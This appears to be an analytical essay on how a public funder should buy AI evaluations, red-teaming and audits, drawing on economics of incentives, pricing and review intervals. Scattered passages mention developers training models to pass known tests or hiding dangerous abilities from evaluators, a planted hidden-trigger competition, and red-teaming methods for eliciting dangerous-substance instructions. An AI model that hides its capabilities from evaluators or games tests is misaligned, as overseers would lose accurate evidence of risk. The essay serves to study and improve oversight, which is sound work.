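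Competition can also prevent much of the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which participants acted as firms and workers. Ratchet effects were substantial without competition, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. The same reasoning applies to evaluators. If four of them share the 40 evaluations, one that has halved its costs can win a larger share by offering to do more, and that offer reveals the saving. But AI evaluation may not have enough competitors. AISI received a single tender for the review of its risk methods, and the British, American and European authorities already buy from some of the same teams.

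Having too few competitors also creates the opposite problem, where evaluators withhold work to push a price up. Suppose one supplier does all 20 red-team exercises at a profit of £20,000 each. If it offers only 16 this year, it loses £80,000, but the repricing rule raises next year's price to about £212,000, even after rescaling. That increase is worth about £230,000 across 20 exercises. If five suppliers do four exercises each, a supplier that withholds all four still loses £80,000 but gains only about £46,000, because the other four suppliers get most of the benefit.

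### Should the funder fix the amount or the price?

Even with honest evaluators, the funder has to choose which part of the plan to hold steady when costs turn out differently from expected. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), compares two simple instructions. A planner can order a quantity, in which case the cost varies, or announce a price and let producers decide how much to supply. If the planner knew everything, the two would give the same result. When costs are uncertain, the advantage of the price is approximately

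σ²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²,

where σ² is the variance of marginal cost, *c* is how fast marginal cost rises with each extra unit, and *b* is how fast marginal benefit falls. Prices are better if costs curve more than benefits, and quantities are better if benefits curve more.

The funder expects the twentieth red-team exercise to cost £200,000 and to be worth the same. Each further exercise costs £10,000 more than the one before, and the cost of every exercise may turn out £40,000 higher or lower than expected. At a fixed price of £200,000, evaluators therefore supply 16 exercises if costs are high or 24 if they are low. If the value of an exercise falls by only £2,000 with each one added, setting a price is worth £64,000 a year more than ordering 20 exercises, because evaluators do more when costs are low and fewer when they are high. If the value falls by £30,000 each time, setting a price is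 £160,000 worse than ordering 20.

Audits that deter rule-breaking are an extreme case of steep benefits. In the lottery with developers A and B, 0.8 audits a year deterred both, and slightly fewer would have deterred only one. A funder should order a fixed number of these audits and pay what they cost. Setting a price works better for red-teaming that searches for faults, because the fifteenth exercise is usually worth about as much as the sixteenth.

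The fixed budget reduces the advantage of prices over fixed targets. A funder that announces a price of £200,000 per exercise has to be able to pay for 24 exercises if evaluators offer them, so it must hold £0.8m in reserve. If it caps purchases at 20, as step 2 of the repricing procedure does, it loses half the gain in the example.

Weitzman's analysis brings up several other considerations that bear on AI evaluation:

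- When marginal cost rises very steeply, as with fixed capacity, the two instructions give nearly the same result. If only a dozen people can do an exercise, a higher price mainly raises their pay.
- Having more independent producers favours prices, because the cheapest then do more of the work. The gain disappears if their costs move together, as they would if every evaluator bought the same automation.
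- If costs tend to be high when benefits are high, quantities are better. A new generation of models could make tests both more expensive and more necessary, and evaluators facing a fixed price would cut back at the worst moment.

The last of these worries me most for repricing, because the hardest tasks also took the largest share of the spending in *AutoformBench*. A funder could reduce the risk by guaranteeing a minimum number of tests on each major new model.

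Weitzman also notes that, before work starts, producers have a reason to mislead the planner under either instruction. Fixed targets do not protect the funder from an evaluator that exaggerates its costs in the first negotiation, and they make the resulting error last longer. The comparison applies to the time between revisions, so it matters less when revisions are frequent.

Some funders might try to combine fixed targets with repricing by letting a contractor swap one kind of work for another at a set rate, such as two evaluations for one red-teaming exercise. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to such trades. It finds that fixed quantities can be more efficient when the goods are imperfect substitutes, and that trading is never the best of the three options when the goods are complements or their benefits are independent. Evaluation and red-teaming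 are often complements, since red-teamers can use a worrying test result to decide where to look. A contractor free to swap would choose whichever was cheaper to produce, and might deliver 60 evaluations with no red-teaming to follow them up.

### Work that is hard to measure

Both schemes count units, but the numbers of exercises and audits are weak measures of how hard anyone looked for problems. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this kind of problem with an agent who divides limited attention among several tasks and is paid according to imperfect measurements. Tying pay more closely to one task makes the agent work harder at it and draws attention away from the rest. The paper's best-known example is a teacher who is paid for test scores and neglects curiosity and writing because the tests don't cover them.

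Rewarding any one task makes less sense as the other tasks become harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well and the worker would respond strongly to being rewarded for it.

Red-teaming has the same problem as teaching. A team with 800 expert days could do 20 exercises of 40 days each, or 26 exercises of about 30 days. Output would appear higher under the second plan, so the repricing rule would cut the price per exercise. The team could then protect its income by doing more exercises and making them even shorter. It would probably drop the days spent following up odd behaviour, which no contract specifies even though it is the purpose of red-teaming.

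Fixed targets with payment per exercise create the same temptation, though only once. A team that can't earn more by doing extra exercises can still save money by doing the same 20 badly. Paying for days instead of exercises removes that incentive, but also removes the reason to work quickly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main remedy, apart from weaker rewards, is to group tasks by how easy they are to measure. The employer gives the measurable tasks to one agent, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. A funder could apply this by repricing automated evaluations, which it can check by rerunning the tests, and hiring red-teamers separately on fixed fees. The European tender does roughly the opposite. Each of its danger lots combines building tests, running them, red-teaming and giving advice, so a contractor under pressure can do less of whichever the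 AI Office finds hardest to judge.

The other solution is better measurement. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies a buyer who pays for a high-quality AI model but may secretly receive a cheaper one. The buyer runs a cheap check first, pays for a more accurate one only when it is worth the cost, and bases the payment on the results. A funder could similarly read every evaluator's report and repeat the experiments in a few doubtful cases. This would cost much less than repeating every experiment, as long as the first reading was good enough to identify the doubtful cases.

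### Holding back payment until the second year

A contract that lasts more than one period must also specify when the money is paid. *The Design of Optimal Dependency and Rewards* (Solan, Tabbach and Zhao, 2025) studies a funder with a fixed sum to reward an agent over two periods. At the start of each period, the agent learns the cost of doing the task and decides whether to do it. The funder sees whether the agent did the task but not what it cost.

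Suppose the task is an audit. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and £1m, and is independent from year to year. The table gives the expected number of audits over two years under three simple rules.

| Two-year budget | All paid for the first audit, in either year | Half available each year | All paid after a second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.4m | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| £1.2m | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

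With £0.4m, the funder should concentrate on getting one audit, because the auditor is unlikely to face low costs in both years. With £1.2m, a large final payment makes it worthwhile for the auditor to do both audits. Solan and colleagues find the same pattern when the funder can choose the rewards more finely. A small budget should go mostly to the first performance and a large one mostly to the second.

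They also find that both rules usually work better if a costly first period tends to be followed by a cheap second one. An evaluator that builds a new test in year one and reruns it in year two might fit this pattern. If £1m is paid only after two performances, half of agents complete both when their costs are the same in each period, and all do when a high cost in one period always comes with an equally low cost in the other.

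Under the rule for large budgets, an auditor will do the first audit for almost nothing only if it trusts the funder's promise to pay for the second. A funder that reprices after the first year would be tempted to cut the second payment because it had just seen the auditor work for so little, and an auditor that expected this would not start. Many public bodies get their money one year at a time, so they may be unable to make the promise. Small evaluators might also run out of cash while waiting for the second payment.

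### What developers learn from the scheme

Developers can prepare for the tests that the budget funds. In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues model a developer that knows which tasks an evaluator will test. In their model, the developer does best by training for those tasks and neglecting others that matter to society, even if the exact questions are secret. They prove that no published, fixed set of tasks can guarantee the socially best model when the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter.

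Drawing the tasks at random and in private works better. A developer that can't predict the test has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up, including dangers it knows about and the evaluator does not. How well this works depends on how closely the developer's guesses about the test match what matters.

The advantage shrinks with repeated testing. In one version of the model, with *N* possible tasks and *k* tested each round, the loss after *t* rounds can be as large as *kt*/(*kt* + *N*) of the worst case. With 100 possible tasks and ten tested per round, it can reach 9% after one round and 50% after ten. Testing fewer tasks per round slows this increase but makes each score noisier. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task, because the developer can learn the existing range from new questions drawn from it.

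A fixed-target scheme can make this worse if it fixes the content of the tests as well as the number. If the funder orders "the same 40 evaluations every year", a developer has three years to learn them. The funder could instead fix only the number and set aside some of the money for replacing tests. Repricing doesn't solve the problem either. Developers can infer from a published rise in the price of cyber exercises that cyber tests are coming, so the funder should delay publishing detailed prices or publish prices only for broad categories.

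If savings from automation pay for ten more red-team exercises but no more audits, developers have more reason to fix failures that red-teamers can provoke, but no added reason to keep accurate records. They can probably also buy the same automation, run the cheaper evaluations themselves and train until the model passes. If the test measures a dangerous ability, so that a low score is reassuring, they might aim to make the ability harder to detect.

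### Finding a price for evaluators

Cost studies are the most direct way to set a price. The funder inspects evaluators' accounts and staff time and pays the average cost plus a margin, much as health services do for hospital treatment. This works even with a single supplier, and Weitzman notes that producers can't hide their true costs for long if someone monitors them. But an evaluator has little reason to cut its costs if its price follows them. Basing the price on the average across several evaluators helps, since an evaluator with below-average costs then keeps the difference.

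With a competitive tender, the funder does not need to inspect accounts. Suppose three equally good evaluators could do an evaluation for £50,000, £70,000 and £100,000. If the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, none of them gains by overstating its cost, and the funder pays £70,000. Forty evaluations then cost £2.8m, which frees £1.2m for six more exercises. If only one firm has automated and the others still need £100,000, the funder still pays £100,000 and saves nothing.

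Tenders also create a ratchet effect, because a firm that bids £50,000 this year reveals something about its costs, and the funder may refuse to pay £70,000 next time. Bidding on price also gives evaluators a reason to skimp on whatever the specification leaves out, so tenders suit automated tests better than red-teaming. But a tender run by the funder reduces the risk of the "rubber stamping" that Brundage and colleagues say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when companies hired their own auditors.

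### Paying developers, or making them pay

Other proposals set incentives for developers instead of prices for evaluators' work. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) argues that if every model that meets a safety threshold may go on sale, developers spend just enough to meet it. It proposes adding a contest in which the regulator rejects models below the threshold, pairs the rest at random, and gives the safer model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Every developer pays for its own safety work whether or not it wins, which makes this an all-pay auction.

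A developer's best spending is then

*p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀^*v* *F*(*z*) d*z*,

where *p* is the cost of reaching the threshold, *v* is what the premium is worth to that developer, and *F*(*z*) is the chance that a rival values it at *z* or less. If those values are spread evenly between zero and £10m, a developer that values the premium at £6m spends £1.8m more than the threshold requires. The average developer spends about £1.7m more.

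In simulations, this raised compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15% compared with a threshold alone. Participation hardly changed when the threshold was very cheap or very expensive to reach. The simulations used made-up valuations and assumed that developers follow the strategy the theory predicts, so the figures illustrate the theory and are not evidence of what real companies would do. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists a version of the paper as *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence*.

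This approach depends mainly on two assumptions, that spending more always makes a model safer and that the regulator can combine everything it cares about into one score. The second raises the several-tasks problem, because developers would compete on the score and neglect what it omits. With only three developers, random pairing also leaves one out, though Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw or sharing the premium by rank. A cash premium from a £10m budget would mean little to a large AI company and would reduce the money available for testing. Offering faster approval instead would cost the funder no money and could be worth far more to the company, but it would give evaluators less time.

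Milestone payments reward a developer for reaching a stated level of safety. In *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, quevivasbien summarises a model, developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which companies race to build advanced AI. In this model, subsidies that depend on a certified safety level, or penalties for falling short of it, can be significantly more effective than subsidies for safety spending.

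Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024), in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, propose that the EU pay a set sum to the first developer to reach each milestone, with red-teamers helping to verify the result. To set this sum, officials would ask developers for the smallest reward that would make them compete and how much they would pay for specialised computer chips. Officials would then offer each developer chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated the reward it needed would probably be matched with a more resource-hungry company and offered chips at too high a price. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that participants have to understand the method and might collude. If there were only three developers, they could easily collude and would rarely be well matched.

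In *AI safety prizes* (2026), Delaney thinks prizes work best when the winner is unpredictable and anybody can check the solution. Poorly chosen conditions invite gaming, and competitors may duplicate work and stop sharing results. Delaney mentions a $50,000 competition to find a hidden trigger that the organisers planted in a model. A public funder could likewise pay evaluators for finding planted faults. Unlike rewards for catching misconduct by companies, these payments would continue when developers behaved well, but skill at finding planted faults might not carry over to real ones.

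Staked capital reverses the payment by having developers put up their own money. In the earlier example, breaking a rule gained a developer £20m and carried a £50m penalty, so deterrence required an audit probability of 0.4. If each developer also had to deposit £50m and lost it when caught, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and one audit a year, assigned by a lottery with equal odds, would deter all three developers. *AME* (2026) finds this trade-off between stakes and audits in a simulation of people who contribute to AI systems. With a 10% chance of audit, more than doubling the stake raised the probability of safe behaviour from about 15% to about 96%.

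Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, design a stake that sorts companies before they enter the market. Suppose a developer pays £10m to enter, and may then earn up to £15m if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A developer with a compliant model that passes 95% of the time expects to earn £14.25m, so it enters, while one with a non-compliant model that passes half the time expects £7.5m and stays out.

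They prove that such a scheme can separate the two groups perfectly only if every random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. Requirements with several parts often fail this condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 85% of dangerous requests in both biology and cyber. One model refuses all the biology requests and 80% of the cyber ones, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a company that switched between them at random with equal probability would refuse 90% of each and pass. The regulator could ban every result that such a mixture might produce, but it would then exclude an honest developer whose single model refused 90% of each.

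In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that governments charge developers a compulsory fee based on their estimated risk and cover them against catastrophes in return. The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers, scored in a way that rewards honest answers. Repricing works better here than it does for evaluators, because a developer that becomes safer pays a lower fee the next year and so has no reason to hold back on safety. It does have a reason to hide evidence of risk, so someone still has to examine the developer.

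The same is true of deposits. In *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a company that deploys an AI agent forfeits a deposit if the agent causes harm. Secure hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computing it used, but only an audit or something like a court can establish that harm occurred. A funder that relied on deposits could buy fewer audits, but each would probably cost more because it would determine who kept tens of millions of pounds and would have to withstand a legal challenge.

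## How often to revise the allocation

A funder's allocation goes out of date as developers change. In the £10m example, suppose C releases a much stronger model and the harm at stake there rises from 10 units to 60. The funder has been spending £5.0m on A, £3.6m on B and £1.4m on C. If it keeps that split, it averts about 110 of the 150 units now at stake. The best split for the new weights is £3.8m, £2.4m and £3.8m, which averts about 123. Keeping the old split therefore means nearly 13 more units of harm a year, or about one for every month of delay.

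With the original weights, the best split averted less than one unit more than a proportional split did, so a funder should probably put more effort into noticing changes like C's than into refining the split.

The funder needs to move money between developers only when one developer changes relative to the others. If the harm at stake doubled at all three, the funder would have a good case for a larger budget, but the best way to divide £10m would stay the same.

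### How fast the loss grows

There is no direct measure of how quickly the harm at stake changes at one developer, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reports a rough indicator. Anthropic's spending on computing doubled about every six months, from $1.39bn in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56bn a year later. The paper treats this as a fast case because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing AI companies and because spending is not the same as physical computing power. A model trained with twice the computing power is also not necessarily twice as dangerous.

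Suppose that C's weight doubles every six months, which is a guess at the fast end, while A's and B's stay the same. The table gives the harm averted as a yearly rate.

| Months since the last review | C's weight | Old split | Best split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 90.2 | 91.3 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 40 | 100.3 | 106.4 | 6.1 |
| 18 | 80 | 120.5 | 140.3 | 19.8 |

The loss is small at first because the split is still close to the best one, but it then grows much faster than C's weight. Even at this pace, waiting six months causes little loss, while waiting eighteen months causes a considerable one.

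### A rule for the interval

Reviews have costs too, including staff time and disruption to work already under way. Let *K* be the cost of one review, in the same units as harm. Suppose that the loss rate rises by *D* units a month for each month since the last review. After *t* months, the funder is losing *Dt* units a month, so the total loss over an interval of *T* months is *DT*²/2. Adding *K* and dividing by *T* gives an average monthly cost of

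*DT*/2 + *K*/*T*.

A longer interval increases the loss from an old split but spreads the cost of the review over more months. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

*T* = √(2*K*/*D*).

If *K* is 4 and *D* is 0.5, the best interval is 4 months and the average cost is 2 units a month. If *D* doubles, the best interval falls to 2.8 months. A funder facing change twice as fast should therefore review about 1.4 times as often.

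The funder doesn't need to know *K* and *D* precisely, because an interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the average cost by only 25%. But with the same numbers, annual reviews would cost 3.3 units a month, 67% more than the minimum.

The formula assumes that the loss rate rises steadily, but in the table it rises slowly at first and then faster. The last £1m of the budget averts about 2.5 units, so a review costing £200,000 has a *K* of about 0.5. With the loss rates in the table, the best first interval is then about 6.5 months. It would be 4.3 months if a review cost £50,000, and just over 10 months if it cost £1m. Even for a developer changing this fast, there is little reason to review every month unless reviews are nearly free.

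These calculations also assume that a review reveals the correct weights. Suppose evaluators find an average of four serious faults a year at A, at random times. They will find none in 37% of quarters, so a quarter with no findings is very weak evidence that A has become safer. A year with none is stronger evidence, because it would happen by chance only 2% of the time. A funder that cut A's share after every quarter with no findings would mostly be reacting to chance. The funder can act quickly on facts that are easy to observe, such as a new release, but should let findings accumulate for longer before acting on them.

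### Why prices need a longer interval

Frequent reviews also weaken evaluators' incentive to find savings if each review resets what they earn. Suppose a new method would save an evaluator £400,000 a year but cost £1m to find. If the funder resets the price every four years, an evaluator that finds the method at the start of the period keeps £1.6m in savings and comes out £600,000 ahead. If it resets the price every year, the evaluator keeps only £400,000 and loses £600,000 overall.

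Even with a four-year period, the evaluator has this incentive only near the start. With three years left, the method still earns £1.2m, but with two years left it earns £0.8m and is no longer worth finding. A rolling rule avoids this by letting the evaluator keep each saving for four years from when the saving begins. The funder then has to track when each saving began, which requires much better cost records.

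Economists call the time between price reviews the regulatory lag. They have studied it mainly for monopolies such as water and electricity companies, where a regulator caps the price and the company keeps whatever it saves until the next review. Cowan (2002), in *Price-cap regulation*, explains that shorter lags weaken the incentive to cut costs if the regulator removes excess profits at each review. But a very long lag is not credible. If a regulator promised to leave a price alone for twenty years, both sides would expect it to intervene after the first large shock.

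The incentive depends on the regulator not acting on what it learns between reviews. If the regulator discovers in the second year of a five-year cap that a company is making unexpectedly large profits, it has to let the company keep them. Cowan thinks politicians find such promises very difficult to keep, and so considers an independent regulator important for price caps to work. The same concern applies to AI evaluation in the United States, where the White House has already intervened in the leadership of the American centre.

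Theory provides less guidance on exactly how long to wait between revisions. Armstrong, Rees and Vickers (1991) studied the question for monopolies in *Optimal regulatory lag under price cap regulation*. *Good Regulatory Lags for Price Cap and Rolling Cap contracts* observes that most such contracts around the world run for four to five years, but that this length does not come from any calculation of what would be best, so an AI funder that copied it would be following custom.

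AI evaluators might also need less time than electricity companies, because AI tests go out of date much faster than network equipment. Jamasb (2020), in *Incentive Regulation of Electricity and Gas Networks in the UK*, argues that long price controls suit energy networks because their equipment often lasts two to four decades. In the example, the evaluator needs to keep the saving for at least two and a half years to recover its £1m. If the price were reset then and the method became useless after three years, the funder would benefit for only the last six months and save £200,000. Under a four-year price, the funder would save nothing, although the evaluator would still have done well.

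*A Sequential Mechanism for Direct Price Regulation* finds that regulatory lag works less well as an incentive when inflation raises a company's costs. An evaluator could face this problem if the salaries of AI specialists rose every year while the price it was paid stayed fixed.

The funder can handle some of this without a review by linking the price to costs that evaluators can't control, such as the market price of computing. In one of Cowan's models, where those outside costs are unrelated to the costs the company does control, the best share to pass on to the buyer is

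γ/(γ + δ),

where γ measures how much the company dislikes risk and δ measures how much the buyer does. If they dislike it equally, each should bear half of any change. A small audit firm that could go bankrupt probably dislikes risk more than a government does, so the government should bear more than half. But a funder with exactly £10m would then have to buy less work when computing became expensive.

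The allocation and the prices can be reviewed on different schedules. A funder could decide every six months how many audits to assign to A, B and C, while keeping the price per audit fixed for three years. Evaluators would keep what they saved if the funder guaranteed them a total amount of work. Moving money between kinds of work every six months is harder, because red-teamers can't become auditors that quickly.

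### Reviews triggered by events

With a fixed calendar, everyone knows when the review will happen, and a developer can't bring it forward or delay it. However, a change at a random time waits half an interval on average for the next review. If reviews are annual, C's jump from 10 to 60 therefore leads to a loss of about 6 units before the funder responds. If C's release triggered a month-long review instead, the loss would be about 1 unit.

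A model release, an incident or a crossed capability threshold could each trigger a review of the allocation. Releases are easy to observe, and the funder can prepare for them if developers give notice, but many are minor updates that do not justify a review. An incident such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is much stronger evidence of danger than a release, but by then the harm has been done, and the publicity may lead the funder to move too much money towards the most recent problem. A threshold on a capability test can give earlier warning if the test is sensitive enough and somebody checks for false alarms before moving any money.

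Energy regulators face a similar choice. Jamasb suggests that long price controls can allow a mid-term review after significant unforeseen changes. In the United States, a regulator or a company can ask to reopen a price decision when important new information justifies it. Jamasb considers reopening decisions this way less suitable for schemes meant to give companies certainty. But Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Regulatory Lag* notes that uncertainty about the date of the next review can encourage companies to control their costs.

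Writing the triggers down in advance also limits the funder's discretion. Heyes (1995), in *Lagged regulation of energy industries*, describes agencies that must update environmental standards as pollution control improves but have considerable freedom over when. AISI's promise to adapt its scope "as necessary" leaves it similar freedom.

Developers can game a published threshold by staying just below it. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, simulate this behaviour among money launderers. The simulation covers 1.4 million artificial bank transactions over ten days, with detection models trained on the first eight days and tested on the last two. In each round, the launderers work out the threshold from which accounts the regulator has frozen, then split large transfers or make fewer of them, at some cost to themselves.

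Ni and colleagues compare a fixed threshold with a scheme that gives banks credit when their earlier risk scores prove accurate. A score loses some weight for each period between the warning and the confirmed result. The table shows how the launderers adapted and how much detection worsened, on average, over the two test days.

| Policy | Factor by which launderers split transfers | Cut in frequency | Fall in detection score |
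|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 2.3 | 35% | 13.7% |
| Credit scheme, scores keep 50% of their weight each period | 1.7 | 22% | 3.9% |
| Credit scheme, scores keep 90% of their weight each period | 1.2 | 9% | 1.2% |

The simulation shows how a known threshold can become less useful once people respond to it, but it does not test more frequent reviews. The better results came from a different scoring scheme, tested on two days of synthetic data against launderers whose behavior followed the model. Ni and colleagues also prove that the loss from a fixed threshold grows in proportion to time. Their upper bound on the loss from the credit scheme also includes a term that grows in proportion to time, though this term becomes very small when early scores keep most of their weight.

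An AI developer could avoid a trigger much as the launderers did. If every release above a certain amount of training compute led to a review, a developer could split one large upgrade into several small ones. The funder could make this harder by adding up all of a developer's changes since the last review and by keeping the exact threshold secret.

### Keeping some money back

A trigger is of little use if the funder has already committed the whole budget. Suppose the funder commits £8m at the start of the year, using the best split for the original weights, and keeps £2m in reserve. When C's weight jumps to 60, the funder spends the whole reserve on C and averts about 121 units. That recovers 84% of what the old split would have lost. A £1m reserve would recover about half, and a £3m reserve nearly all of it.

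If nothing changes, the funder can spend the £2m as it would have done anyway, and the only drawback is the delay. Public bodies funded one year at a time face a larger risk, because they may lose whatever they haven't spent by the end of the year. Losing the whole £2m in a quiet year would mean 5.9 fewer units, while having it in a year when C's weight jumped would gain 10.5. The reserve would still be worth holding if the chance of such a jump were above 36%. If the funder set a date by which any unused reserve goes to the existing allocation, the reserve would be worth holding at a much lower probability.

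Because specialists are scarce, the funder may also have to pay evaluators a retainer to keep some staff available, which uses up part of the reserve every year.

### Continuous revision

A funder could also revise payments after every round of results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, model a planner that does this without knowing the participants' preferences. Each round, the planner sets taxes and subsidies, observes how everyone responds, and updates its estimate of their preferences. It also makes small random changes to the payments, which shrink over time, because it learns more from responses to different amounts. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average gap between the results and the best possible outcome falls towards zero as the rounds continue.

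The proof depends on people responding to each round's payments without considering how their behaviour will affect later payments. Evaluators that look ahead would bring back the ratchet effect. The model also requires many rounds. Automated tests could provide them, since results arrive within days, but six-month audits could not. A funder that wanted to revise continuously could do so when choosing which AI model to test next, and review prices and audits less often.

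Small random changes to the allocation could be useful even with less frequent reviews. A funder that always gives developer A £5m never learns what another £500,000 would achieve there. Varying the amounts slightly each period would provide some evidence about the marginal value of funding, though this would take a long time with only three developers.

### Changes planned in advance

Some changes are predictable enough that the funder can schedule them when it first sets the allocation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* indicates how much this could matter. In its model, a regulator decides how an AI company divides its computing power among research on stronger models, research on safety, and serving customers over 18 months, during which the company's systems surpass top human experts. The regulator aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting what customers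 lose. The main scenario starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and not an estimate of the real risk.

The regulator has to choose constant shares before it knows how well safety research will work. In ten of the 13 possibilities the paper considers, safety research does not also speed up the development of stronger models, and the chosen shares leave the chance of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than constant shares chosen with full knowledge would. Among the other three, the largest increase in the main scenario is 4.9 or 5.9 points, depending on whether customers can use the computing power that becomes free at the end.

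This comparison covers only constant shares, so it doesn't show that an allocation should be set once and left alone. Letting the shares change as capability rises gives considerably better results. The best constant shares paid for by customers reduce the chance of catastrophe to 57.7%, while a plan with twelve stages reduces it to 51.0%. A plan with a single switch reaches 52.1%, more than four-fifths of the improvement. The best plans spend heavily on safety research early, because the knowledge gained protects the company for the rest of the period.

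The model leaves out much of what makes revision necessary for a public funder. It has only one company, which does as the regulator says, so it has no equivalent of C suddenly becoming as dangerous as A. Its assumptions about how risk rises with capability are also based on judgement. Still, building tests is like safety research in that early work remains useful later. A funder could write a similar switch into a three-year plan, spending more on building tests at first and moving some of that money to red-teaming once an AI model reaches a stated level of ability. Contractors would know about the switch when they signed, so they could hire for it.

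## Tests of allocation rules on AI systems and in simulation

Researchers have tested a few adaptive allocation rules on results from real AI systems. These tests give some idea of how much more a funder can find by spending the same money differently. However, most of the rules divide effort among tests of one system rather than among developers.

### Choosing the next trial

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* uses records of an AI agent that handled airline customers' requests, such as bookings, changes and cancellations. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ran the agent and played the customer. The records cover 824 trials across 70 scenarios, with 6 to 17 trials per scenario. The agent failed roughly two-fifths of the trials, but had no failures in 24 of the scenarios.

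Failures differ in importance, so each scenario has a fixed impact score. The score is 5 if the task includes an irreversible action, 4 if it includes a change that needs payment or confirmation, 3 if it includes any other change, and 1 if it only involves looking something up. The evaluator has a fixed number of trials and aims to find failures with the highest total score.

Thompson sampling is a method for deciding which scenario to run next. It keeps a probability distribution over each scenario's failure rate, which is Beta(1 + *f*, 1 + *s*) after *f* failures and *s* passes. Before each trial, it draws one rate at random from each distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score, and picks the scenario with the highest product. The distribution is wide when there are few results and narrows as they accumulate, so a scenario with few trials still occasionally gets a high draw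 and is run again.

Suppose a cancellation with an impact of 5 has passed all three of its trials, and a lookup with an impact of 1 has failed all three. The cancellation still has about a 50% chance of having the higher product of impact and failure rate. If it had passed ten out of ten trials, that chance would be about 16%.

A second version also predicts each scenario's failure rate from features that the evaluator knows before any trial, such as whether the task involves a payment. The prediction counts as much as two trials, so actual results soon outweigh it.

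The table compares these methods with simpler ones. The percentages show how much each rule found relative to an "oracle" that knew every recorded result in advance.

| Rule for choosing the next trial | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each scenario in turn | 25% | 37% | 81% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66% | 70% | Over 99% |
| Highest failure rate × impact | 82% | 83% | Over 99% |
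| Thompson sampling | 82% | 90% | Over 99% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86% | 90% | Over 99% |

Thompson sampling accounts for only a small part of the difference between 25% and 86%. Most of it comes from retesting scenarios that have failed and favouring high-impact ones, which a much simpler rule also does. Thompson sampling has a clearer advantage at 300 trials, because the simpler rule keeps picking one scenario in ten at random however much evidence it has gathered.

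The scoring also overstates the value of every adaptive rule, because it counts a repeat failure as much as a new one. With 50 trials, the "each in turn" rule runs 50 different scenarios once each and finds about 22 failures, none of them repeats. Thompson sampling with features finds about 44, but some are repeats because it goes back to scenarios that have already failed. A developer fixing a fault learns far more from the first failure than from the fifth. A fairer score would give less credit for each repeat, as the greedy rule does for overlapping tests.

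The advantage shrinks with a larger budget because the records run out. They contain only about 350 failures, and an evaluator who runs 700 of the 824 trials will see most of those failures under any rule. Once an adaptive rule has used up the trials from scenarios that can fail, it has to use the rest of its budget on scenarios that never fail. Those scenarios take up 3% of a 50-trial budget but 23% of a 700-trial budget. In a live evaluation, the evaluator could rerun a failing scenario indefinitely, but would eventually learn little from each repeat. This experiment does not measure how much an evaluator learns from repeats.

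Replaying old records has other limits. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* repeats the comparison 30 times, but each repetition only reshuffles the same 824 results. Its statistical tests therefore show that the ranking doesn't depend on the order of the trials, but they can't show that it would hold for another agent or industry. The agent also stays the same, while a real developer might repair faults or hide them between tests. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) finds that past success rates are a good guide to which attacks to try first, but that fresh results become more valuable once safeguards change.

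Rare failures are the most serious gap for safety work. A scenario that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten trials in a row, so some of the 24 "safe" scenarios may not be safe. The airline agent failed often enough for a rule to learn from 50 trials, but 50 trials would be too few to learn about a failure that happens once in 100,000 requests.

### Many cheap queries or fewer costly ones

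In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures before anyone sees one. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

The method converts each elicitation probability *p* to a score of −ln(−ln *p*). Among the worst queries, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In one set of tests, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

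They also applied the method to a red-teaming budget. A red-teamer wants to find the single query most likely to make a model give instructions for producing a dangerous substance. The AI model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes queries cheaply, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes better ones at 10 to 100 times the price. With a tenfold price difference, the red-teamer might have to choose between 50,000 queries from Haiku and 5,000 from Sonnet.

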